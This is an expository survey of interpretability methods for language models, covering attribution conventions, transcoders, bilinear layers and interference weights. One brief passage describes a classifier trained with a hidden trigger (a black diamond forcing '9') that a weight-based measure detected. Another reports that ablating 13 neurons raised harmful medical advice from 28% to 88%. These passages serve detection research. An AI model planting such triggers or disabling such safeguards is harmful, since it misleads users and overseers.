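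Whether GIM improves the measured strength depends on what the score is for. Edin and colleagues compare the redundant positions to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Each is responsible, even though the prisoner would have died from either shot alone. Comprehensiveness suits this view because it removes tokens in growing groups. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a single patch should prefer the recomputed softmax, since GIM is designed to depart from that effect. GIM also doesn't add information about the function, since two high scores don't show whether the head needs both positions or only one.

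## Neuron nonlinearities

A neuron's activation function takes only one number, the pre-activation z, whereas an attention weight depends on a query, a key and every competing position. The three common activation functions all multiply z by a factor that also depends on z. Each cell in the table gives the output, with the slope in brackets.

| Function | z = −2 | z = −0.1 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
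| ReLU: z · (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) |
| GELU: z · Φ(z) | −0.05 (−0.09) | −0.05 (0.42) | 0.84 (1.08) | 3.00 (1.01) |
| SiLU: z · sigmoid(z) | −0.24 (−0.09) | −0.05 (0.45) | 0.73 (0.93) | 2.86 (1.09) |

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and sigmoid(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

Most language models in use today have gated units, according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, which produce a signal a and a gate b. Its activation is a · SiLU(b) in SwiGLU and a · ReLU(b) in ReGLU. If b is very negative, the gate is closed and a has little effect on the activation.

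### Thresholds

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1) and x is 0.95. The slope is zero, so gradient times activation is zero too. But raising x by 0.1 switches the neuron on, and raising it to 3 gives an output of 2. The slope would also be zero at x = −50, so it can't distinguish a neuron just below its threshold from one far below it.

The slope of an active ReLU neuron doesn't show where its threshold lies. At x = 3, the neurons ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2.9) both have a slope of 1 and a gradient-times-activation score of 3. If x falls by 0.5, the output of ReLU(x − 1) falls by 0.5, but the output of ReLU(x − 2.9) falls by only 0.1 because it reaches zero at x = 2.9.

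For a plain ReLU, dividing the output by the slope gives the distance to the threshold, which is 2 for one neuron and 0.1 for the other. This doesn't work for transcoder features whose activation drops abruptly to zero at a positive threshold. A feature with an activation of 2.0 might switch off at 1.8 or at 0.1. The researcher can look up the threshold in the transcoder's parameters, but no score contains it.

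GELU and SiLU have no flat region, but their slope at a point can be negative even when a large increase in the input raises the output. At z = −2, the slope of GELU is −0.09. A linear estimate from this slope gives a decrease of 0.43 when z rises to 3, but the output rises by 3.04.

RelP, the modified form of attribution patching, avoids the wrong sign by holding the factor Φ(z) constant and using it as the slope. At z = −2, it predicts a rise of 0.11, which is still far too small. But if a patch sets z to zero, RelP predicts the change exactly. From z = 1, for example, the output falls by 0.84, as RelP predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 1.08. For ReLU, RelP's slope is the same as the gradient.

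### Edges between features through an MLP

With sparse autoencoders before and after an MLP layer, a researcher can ask how strongly an earlier feature influences a later one. Let s be the earlier feature's activation and t the later one's. Leaving out normalisation, and assuming that the later feature is active, the slope is

∂t/∂s = Σ_k (w_k · d) · f′(z_k) · (o_k · e)

The sum runs over all neurons k in the layer, of which GPT-2 Small has 3,072. Here d is the earlier feature's decoder vector, e is the later feature's encoder vector, w_k and o_k are the neuron's input and output weights, and f′(z_k) is the slope of its activation function at its current pre-activation.

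Everything in the formula except f′(z_k) is fixed. With ReLU neurons, f′(z_k) is 1 or 0, so each prompt selects a different subset of the terms. An invented layer with three neurons is enough to reverse the sign of an edge:

| Neuron | (w_k · d) · (o_k · e) | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 2 | −1.5 | off | on |
| 3 | 0.5 | on | on |
| Slope of the edge | | 1.5 | −1 |

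The earlier feature excites the later one on prompt A and inhibits it on prompt B, although the weights are the same.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the limits of patching on a single input with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose patching on one input shows that this feature helps activate a later feature. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname is present. Averaging the scores over many inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the average doesn't show how important the connection is on any particular input.

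### What transcoders make linear

A transcoder replaces the whole sum over neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the score of an edge between two transcoder features is then the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight, as in an attribution graph. Apart from the normalisation divisor and any attention heads between the two features, only the activation depends on the input.

Each feature's own threshold remains nonlinear. If c_i is the fixed weight from earlier feature i, the later feature's activation is

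t = ReLU(Σ_i c_i · s_i + other inputs)

where the other inputs include the bias, token embeddings and errors. Say the weight from the Polish-surname feature is 2, and everything else adds up to −3. At an activation of 1, the total is −1 and the later feature is off. At 2 the later feature's activation is 1, and at 4 it is 5. The scores of the surname feature are 2, 4 and 8, so they rise in proportion to its activation, while the later feature's activation does not.

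We can answer both questions about surnames with this formula, at least for the transcoder. Any other feature with a large enough positive contribution can activate the later feature, and a Polish surname does not activate it when the surname feature's activation is below 1.5. Whether these answers also hold for the original MLP depends on how faithful the transcoder is to it.

The fixed weights can suggest what a feature detects before anyone looks at an example. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a first-layer GPT-2 feature by the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects surnames. The researchers describe these as primarily Polish, although "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

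Transcoders don't seem to be harder to interpret than sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. The difference is too small to show that transcoders are easier to interpret.

### Scoring a product

A gated unit multiplies two signals, and there are several ways to divide credit for the product between them. For example, if f = ab with a = 2 and b = 3, then f = 6.

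| Convention | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half-split: halve both gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Frozen gate: treat b as a constant | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The function is the same in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from the convention. A researcher who sees scores of 6 and 0 can't conclude that b has no effect, because setting b to zero makes the output zero.

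The best convention depends on the question. The full gradient gives the exact effect of changing one input while the other stays fixed. For example, the slope in a is 3, and raising a from 2 to 3 raises f by 3, while the half-split predicts a rise of 1.5. Freezing b is also correct when b doesn't change, as in this example. If both inputs go to zero, the output falls by 6, which matches the half-split's total, while the full gradient predicts a drop of 12.

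Such products aren't just textbook examples. *CP-MLPs* (2026) points out that for both ReLU and SiLU, g(z) − g(−z) = z. Two gated neurons can therefore compute an exact product:

a · g(b) − a · g(−b) = ab

With SiLU, a = 2 and b = 3, the two terms contribute 5.72 and 0.28, which add up to 6. Keeping only the neuron with the larger contribution preserves 95% of the output on this input, but at b = −3 the other neuron supplies most of the output. When the paper trained small networks to compute a product of two inputs, networks with two gated neurons learned it to nearly the computer's full numerical precision.

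### The convention in ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP scores to build attribution graphs of MLP neurons and then describes groups of neurons automatically. Its main model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has SwiGLU neurons. The rules for the model's nonlinear steps are as follows.

| Step | Rule | Equivalent for the product ab |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU(b) = b · sigmoid(b) | Freeze the sigmoid | 6 and 0 |
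| Gated neuron, a · SiLU(b) | Halve the gradient to both factors | 3 and 3 |
| Attention weight times value | Freeze the attention weight | 6 and 0 |
| RMSNorm | Freeze the divisor | 6 and 0 |

For a gated neuron with activation a · SiLU(b), ADAG adopts the half-split convention, which gives a and b half of the activation each. If a = 2 and b = 3, the activation is 2 · SiLU(3) = 5.72, and each gets 2.86. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient would give 5.72 to a and 6.53 to b, which add up to more than twice the activation.

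Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use halving so that the scores at each layer add up to the score of the output, a property called conservation. Without halving, every gated layer would roughly double the total. Freezing the gate also conserves the total, since 6 + 0 and 3 + 3 both equal 6. Conservation therefore rules out the full gradient but doesn't decide between halving and freezing, and RelP uses halving for MLP gates and freezing for attention.

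Under this choice, an upstream neuron gets credit in the graph for opening a gate but not for making a head attend to a certain token. Attention patterns and gates both control how much of a signal passes through, so treating them differently needs a reason other than conservation. ADAG leaves attributions for queries and keys to future work.

The rules work well for finding important neurons. In their earlier paper on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues tested them on prompts where Llama 3.1 8B has to match a verb to its subject. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing all others with their averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. The test doesn't isolate the half-split rule, so it isn't evidence that halving is better than freezing.

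The choice of what to count as a neuron made a bigger difference. Circuits built from the activations before the MLP's output matrix were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because the activation function gives the neurons' own axes a special role, whereas each output entry mixes all the neurons.

This may help to explain a result from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues that was less favourable for neurons. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the performance on a similar task, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output entries as their "neurons".

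### Inactive features

Suppressing a feature can affect a model's output. Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, so the model can answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it omits both the suppressed "can't answer" features and the inhibition that turned them off.

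Gradients can miss the effect of a feature that keeps another feature off. Suppose the default input to a "can't answer" feature is 4 and a "known name" feature contributes −5. The total is −1, so the "can't answer" feature is off and its gradient is zero. The gradient predicts that removing the "known name" feature will have no effect, but removing it would raise the "can't answer" feature from 0 to 4.

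With a transcoder, one can still compute the two contributions, 4 and −5, because the part before the threshold is linear. But it is hard to know which inactive feature to examine, because a large transcoder has millions of features and almost all of them are off on any prompt, usually for uninteresting reasons.

One remedy is to compare two similar prompts. If the question is about an invented person such as "Michael Batkin", the model says that it doesn't know, and the "can't answer" features appear in the graph. The researcher then computes the inputs to the same features on both prompts and looks for differences:

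| Input to the "can't answer" feature | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 4 |
| "Known name" feature | 0 | −5 |
| Total before the threshold | 4 | −1 |
| Activation | 4 | 0 |

The method depends on choosing a good second prompt, because it misses any feature that is off on both prompts. In a real model, attention patterns and normalisation divisors also differ between the prompts, so they may account for part of the difference.

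Graphs of SwiGLU neurons have a similar gap. These neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero, but a neuron with a closed gate has an activation close to zero and so a tiny score. ADAG traces from the sum of the five largest logits and drops neurons whose score is below 0.5% of that sum.

Neurons that do the suppressing are easier to find because they are active. The ADAG paper studied a prompt that sometimes causes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, and found a group of 13 neurons that seems to steer the model away from such advice. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

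### Bilinear layers

Changing the model can avoid the problem of activation functions altogether. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated layers without an activation function, in which each neuron computes a plain product, (w · x)(v · x). For any output direction, such as the encoder vector of a later feature, the whole layer is then a quadratic form:

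output = Σ_ij Q_ij · x_i · x_j

The matrix Q depends only on the weights, so it is a complete functional description of the layer in that direction for every input. No such matrix exists when the gate has a SiLU.

A quadratic form can always be rewritten as a weighted sum of squares, in which the directions are the eigenvectors of Q and the weights are its eigenvalues. For the product ab, this gives

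ab = ½ · ((a + b)/√2)² − ½ · ((a − b)/√2)²

At (2, 3), the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which add to 6. At (2, 0), they are 1 and −1, which cancel, so the output is zero unless both inputs are present.

Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. An output feature they call "not-good" is active on words such as "not" and "never", and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. These two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, and 0.76 for large activations.

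They say they cherry-picked this circuit, but low-rank structure seems common. In three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75. That figure covers only inputs that activate the feature. Correlations were generally lower on other inputs, so the two eigenvectors are less reliable for predicting when a feature stays off. The correlation also depends on the sparse autoencoder. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

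Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors successfully in a public challenge to find the hidden rule of an image classifier. The classifier outputs "true" if an image of a digit resembles a particular image of a "1" or its negative. After retraining the classifier with a bilinear layer, they found a single large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computes this similarity. They didn't need the dataset or a hint, but the method doesn't work on the original network.

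### Comparing functions exactly

Bilinear layers also let researchers test whether two networks compute the same function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extend the bilinear design to attention by replacing the softmax pattern with a product of two linear patterns. A model made of such parts is a polynomial. The paper defines a similarity between two models, computed from their weights alone, that is 1 exactly when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

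At (1, 1), the functions ab and (a² + b²)/2 both have a gradient of (1, 1) and integrated gradients of ½ and ½ from a zero baseline, but their similarity under this measure is 0. The measure corresponds to scaling the functions' outputs on normally distributed inputs and comparing them without subtracting their means. Compared this way, the two functions are uncorrelated.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also trained a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal this change, but their measure detected it and traced it to the output for "9". A similarity below 1 is harder to interpret because real activations aren't normally distributed and a small difference in the measure could correspond to a large difference on the inputs that matter.

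### The cost in performance

The loss in performance seems small, at least at the sizes tested so far. Pearce and colleagues trained models with about 30 million parameters and different MLPs:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

A SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but this advantage almost disappeared when both models had the same training time. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that a 500-million-parameter model with bilinear MLPs and modified attention needed about 4% more data to match the ordinary version. Because of several caveats, the author's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Both experiments used models much smaller than current frontier models.

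*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), however, reports that bilinear layers lag behind SwiGLU in some settings. It proposes an activation function that reportedly closes the gap and keeps the weights readable, but with this function the layer is no longer exactly quadratic.

Existing models are harder to convert, but Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers by fine-tuning. They replaced sigmoid(b) in the gate with sigmoid(βb) and lowered β from 1 to 0. At β = 0 the factor is always ½, so the gate is linear. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a control model with the same amount of extra training, and the gap was still shrinking. This earlier result contradicts the claim in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that a bilinear layer requires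 training from scratch.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and derives the best quadratic approximation to its MLPs. In the paper's networks, the approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. High explained variance doesn't guarantee that the approximation preserves thresholds. For a single ReLU with normally distributed z, the best quadratic is about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², which explains 97% of the variance. But at z = −3, where the neuron is off, the quadratic outputs about 0.5.

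## From one prompt to all inputs: connection weights and interference

Unlike an attribution score, which is computed for one prompt, the matrix of a bilinear layer applies to every input. Ordinary transformers also have fixed parameters, and multiplying them gives a fixed weight between any two features. If people could interpret those weights, they could learn what drives a feature in general without collecting scores prompt by prompt.

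*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that in image models, we can read how concepts interact on all inputs directly from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder. But in language models, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features with no apparent relation.

### Virtual weights

Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it linearly. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can therefore multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one, even with many layers in between. They call the products virtual weights. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is

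V(s,t) = (Σ_ℓ d_ℓ) · e

where d_ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e is the target's encoder vector, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. In the earlier example of an attribution graph edge, d = (1, 2) and e = (2, −0.5) gave a product of 1 on both prompts. That product is the virtual weight. The edge weights of 0.5 and 0.25 differed only because the normalisation divisors did.

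Up to the divisor, the virtual weight is therefore a functional description of what the source contributes to the target's input through the residual stream. But this contribution may never occur on real text if the two features are never active together.

Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model by virtual weight. Many of the strongest led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. They then examined all connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this result only suggestive, because the features might be active together in other text.

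### How unrelated features become connected

The likely cause is the limited width of the residual stream. A stream with n entries has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more features than that, some of them must overlap. For example, three features in a two-dimensional stream can be spaced at most 120 degrees apart, which makes the dot product of any two of their unit vectors −0.5. If each feature's encoder points in the same direction as its decoder, each feature has a weight of −0.5 to both of the others, even though these connections serve no purpose in the model.

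Wider streams make the typical overlap smaller, but the number of features also grows. The dot product of two random unit vectors with 768 entries, the width of GPT-2 Small, typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. Among a million such vectors, the largest dot product with any given one is about 0.18. Trained features aren't random, but the example shows how accidental weights can exceed weak connections that the model needs.

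Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described the same problem for whole connections and named it weight superposition. Suppose the model would ideally have a weight W from feature i to feature j. When both layers have more features than dimensions, this weight also adds something to the connection from k to l:

W · (dot product of i and k) · (dot product of j and l)

If W = 10 and the dot products are 0.3 and 0.4, this unrelated weight adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the second connection. Every connection receives such contributions from all the others.

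An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour on real data. It would still affect the model on an input that activated both of the features it connects. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A functional description that covers only ordinary text can omit interference weights, but one meant to cover arbitrary inputs must include them.

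### Weighting connections by data

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on a dataset. One version, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also used, is expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA(s,t) = V(s,t) · mean of [a_s if a_t > 0, otherwise 0]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of source and target, and the mean covers all tokens. It is the average attribution score along the residual stream, counting only tokens where the target is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

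TWERA(s,t) = V(s,t) · mean of (a_s · a_t) / mean of a_t

The table applies both to three invented pairs. In the second pair, the target is active on 1% of tokens. On those tokens, its activation is always 2 and the source's is 3.

| Pair | Virtual weight | Behaviour on the data | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features | 5 | Never active together | 0 | 0 |
| Related features | 0.5 | Source active whenever the target is | 0.015 | 1.5 |
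| Inhibition | −5 | Source always switches the target off | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the intended result, since a weight of 5 between features that never occur together has no effect on the data. The third row is a mistake. A "known name" feature that always turns off the "can't answer" feature is never active at the same time as its target, so more effective suppression makes the pair look more like interference.

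When the researchers sorted the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. A feature for Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated concepts disappeared. But some connections with tiny virtual weights also moved up a long way, so TWERA does more than remove large accidental weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA's results depend on the dataset, which makes it less reliable as a weight-based method. The objection is fair, because TWERA is an average of attribution scores and, like the averages discussed earlier, doesn't determine the function.

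### A toy model of interference

Real models come without a list of the connections they are supposed to have. Olah and colleagues therefore trained small networks for which the right connections were known. The simplest takes 100 features, compresses them into 20 dimensions and has to recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

The matrix U = WᵀW contains the virtual weights. It has 10,000 entries, compared with 2,000 in W. The ideal U has a positive weight from each feature to itself and zeros everywhere else, so only 100 of its 10,000 entries are nonzero.

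The researchers trained a second copy of the network from a different random start and compared the two. The wanted weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In this network the wanted weights are also the largest, so dropping small weights would be enough to remove the interference.

A harder version imitates a layer that computes ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix. It compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions, and its wanted and unwanted weights overlap in size. The team had seen the same kind of overlap in a real one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

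Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference:

- The interference weight is the observed weight minus the ideal weight.
- A weight counts as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the connection has an interference of −0.3 under the first definition but is entirely real under the second. An accidental weight that cancels another error also counts as real under the second definition, but as interference under the first.

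Both definitions require too much computation for large models because they apply to every pair of features. A transcoder with 10 million features has up to 100 trillion pairs. The researchers therefore tested substitutes that require less computation in the toy model, including the size of the weight, the two expected attributions and how often the connection is used. They treated a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by the total benefit of the weights they selected than by the number of real weights they found, which suggests that most of the real weights they missed were unimportant.

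Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. The note shows that compression alone can produce interference weights, but it does not show how many a language model has.

### Every weight in a one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, addressed that question with a real transformer whose weights are few enough to multiply out completely. It has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 256 entries, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and rewrote the model as six families of virtual weights. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions a token can occupy.

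| Family | Size | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position to output logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Features to output logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position to output logits | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position to features | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Query token or position with key token or position | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

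The original 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. These weights, together with an error term for the transcoder, reproduce the original model's output exactly.

In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The direct path, the attention heads and the MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all three score "E" fairly highly, so it has the highest total. The largest weight from "IN" straight to the logits promotes "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set.

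Turner and colleagues use two measures to judge such weights. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities, measured as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. Since the slope of this divergence is zero, as in edge attribution patching, the estimate uses its curvature:

effectiveness = ½ · mean of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the weight's effect on every logit, and Var_p is the variance of those effects over the vocabulary, weighted by the output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, this becomes

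effectiveness = ½ · w² · mean of s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)

where s is the activation of the source and p_j the probability of token j. Suppose a source has s = 1 on 1% of tokens. A weight of 5 to a token whose probability is then one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000001. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.0008, which is 6,400 times larger.

For each weight that leads to a feature, the researchers recompute the feature's activation without that weight and apply the feature's threshold to the result. This detects inhibition that the expected attributions miss, such as a "known name" feature keeping the "can't answer" feature off.

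Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight to the logit of token j, the change in loss at one position is

log(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w if j is the actual next token,

and only the logarithm if it isn't. With s·w = 1 and p_j = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when j comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when it doesn't. The weight is therefore helpful if j comes next in more than 13.5% of such cases. For "IN" and "utions" this never happens, so the weight raises the loss every time it has an effect.

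### What the weights revealed

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved it out of the top results, which were then upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

Large weights weren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connected to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights connected to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranked the Arabic weights lower, but some harmful weights remained among the most effective.

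A feature for newlines in program code was harder to explain. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, which suggested that it responds to certain places in the text. But position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The newline token itself had a small weight, and other whitespace tokens had strongly negative weights. The feature depends on attention to earlier code such as "public". Newlines and other whitespace attend to this code about equally, but other whitespace needs much more input from attention to activate the feature because of its negative weights. The largest weights did not help to find this rule, so a researcher had to combine several families of weights.

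Turner and colleagues then measured helpfulness for 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But the distribution has no gap, so researchers have to choose where to draw the line between real and interference weights.

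They also removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The intact model's loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about the number of parameters in the original model, badly impaired performance.

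Many of the weights that remain after pruning seem to be real. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Even counting only weights with a statistically significant benefit, the whole model would have tens of millions. Many of these help very little, and the researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights would account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% for 99%. The 2.43% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters.

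Turner and colleagues suspect that no other ranking would do much better than ranking by effectiveness, although the 90% estimate seems to leave some room for improvement. That estimate is based on removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect, as it did for the redundant attention heads in Ye's sorting models.

The study has other limits. The transcoder's error term has no scores, some transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. These problems don't affect the "utions" example, because both ends of that connection are tokens, so interference would exist even with perfect features. How common interference is in large models is unknown. Computing helpfulness for every weight took too much compute even here, and effectiveness also scales badly for most families.

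### Exact but hard to read

For this one-layer model, the researchers have a formula that is complete and exact apart from the inner workings of the transcoder's error term. It predicts the output on any input, but nobody can understand the model by reading 331 million numbers. A functional description therefore has to be intelligible as well as exact.

Elhage and colleagues had already met the same difficulty in an even simpler model, with one attention layer and no MLP. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of how each attended token affects each output token has 2.5 billion entries per head. They compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database, because the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there is far too much detail to keep in mind.

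Parts of such a table can still be informative. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies depends only on "keep", whether it attends from "in" or "at". The researchers identified this error from the weights, and it could not be predicted from any single attribution score.

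Better units might make the description shorter without making it less accurate. Suppose each of 100 French word endings raises the logits of the same 100 French word beginnings by the same amount. Describing this with direct token-to-token connections takes 10,000 weights, but adding a single "French" unit in between reduces that to 200. Turner and colleagues think finding such units is more promising than improving the filter.

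One can also train a model to have few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most weights to zero during training. On a set of simple tasks, its circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit severely impaired the model on the circuit's task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. But sparser weights make a model less capable at a given size. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such circuits were small and interpretable but sometimes unfaithful to the model's computation.

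### Connections through attention

In a deeper model, a fixed weight between two features describes only part of their interaction, even with perfect units. The virtual weight describes influence along the residual stream at a single token position. When a head carries information from an earlier token, as in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the contribution (normalisation aside) is the source activation times a fixed factor times the attention weight. The attention weight changes with the prompt. If the source activation is 1 and the fixed factor is 2, the contribution is 1.8 when the attention weight is 0.9 and 0.2 when it is 0.1. The virtual weight could be zero in both cases. ERA and TWERA also leave out these contributions.

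A researcher could list a fixed weight for every head, but signals can also pass through several heads in a row, so two features a few layers apart can have hundreds of thousands of fixed weights between them. Knowing which weights matter on a given input also requires a rule for where each head attends. The one-layer model avoids most of this because a signal can pass through only one head, and the attention scores depend only on tokens and positions.

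Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections in their larger models difficult to understand, and named attention as one reason. They had more success in a few cases. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the global weights into "harmful requests" features came from features for specific categories of harm. The weights between features active on addition problems were also mostly interpretable once the researchers excluded all other features.

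## Functions that have been written out

Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is a good case for a complete functional description because there are only 10,000 possible pairs. Ameisen and colleagues could run Claude 3.5 Haiku on every pair and record how active each feature was.

### From a graph to a function

An attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows three paths from the two numbers to the answer, 95. One path handles the final digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the sum's size, at low and moderate precision, and lead to features for sums near 92. Later features combine this information to produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

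The label "_6 + _9" can't come from the graph alone. The edge scores show that both numbers contributed to the feature on this prompt, but at least four rules fit that observation:

| Possible rule for the feature | Active on how many of the 10,000 pairs | Pattern on a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers are 36 and 59 | 1 | One point |
| The first ends in 6 and the second in 9 | 100 | Evenly spaced points |
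| The sum is 95 | 96 | One diagonal line |
| The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 | Parallel diagonal lines |

To tell such rules apart, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation at the "=" token, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The plot describes the feature completely on this domain because it shows the activation for every possible input.

The plot is a table of 10,000 numbers, and a label such as "sums near 92" summarises it in a form a person can use. The table describes the feature without error, but the label doesn't specify how close to 92 a sum must be. Neither covers three-digit numbers or sums written out in words. Both also describe the transcoder rather than the model itself, and even the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

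The plots show how each feature depends on the two numbers being added, but not how it depends on earlier features. To find the dependence on earlier features, the researchers used virtual weights and kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Features for one number feed into features for combinations such as "_6 + _9", which feed into features for sums.

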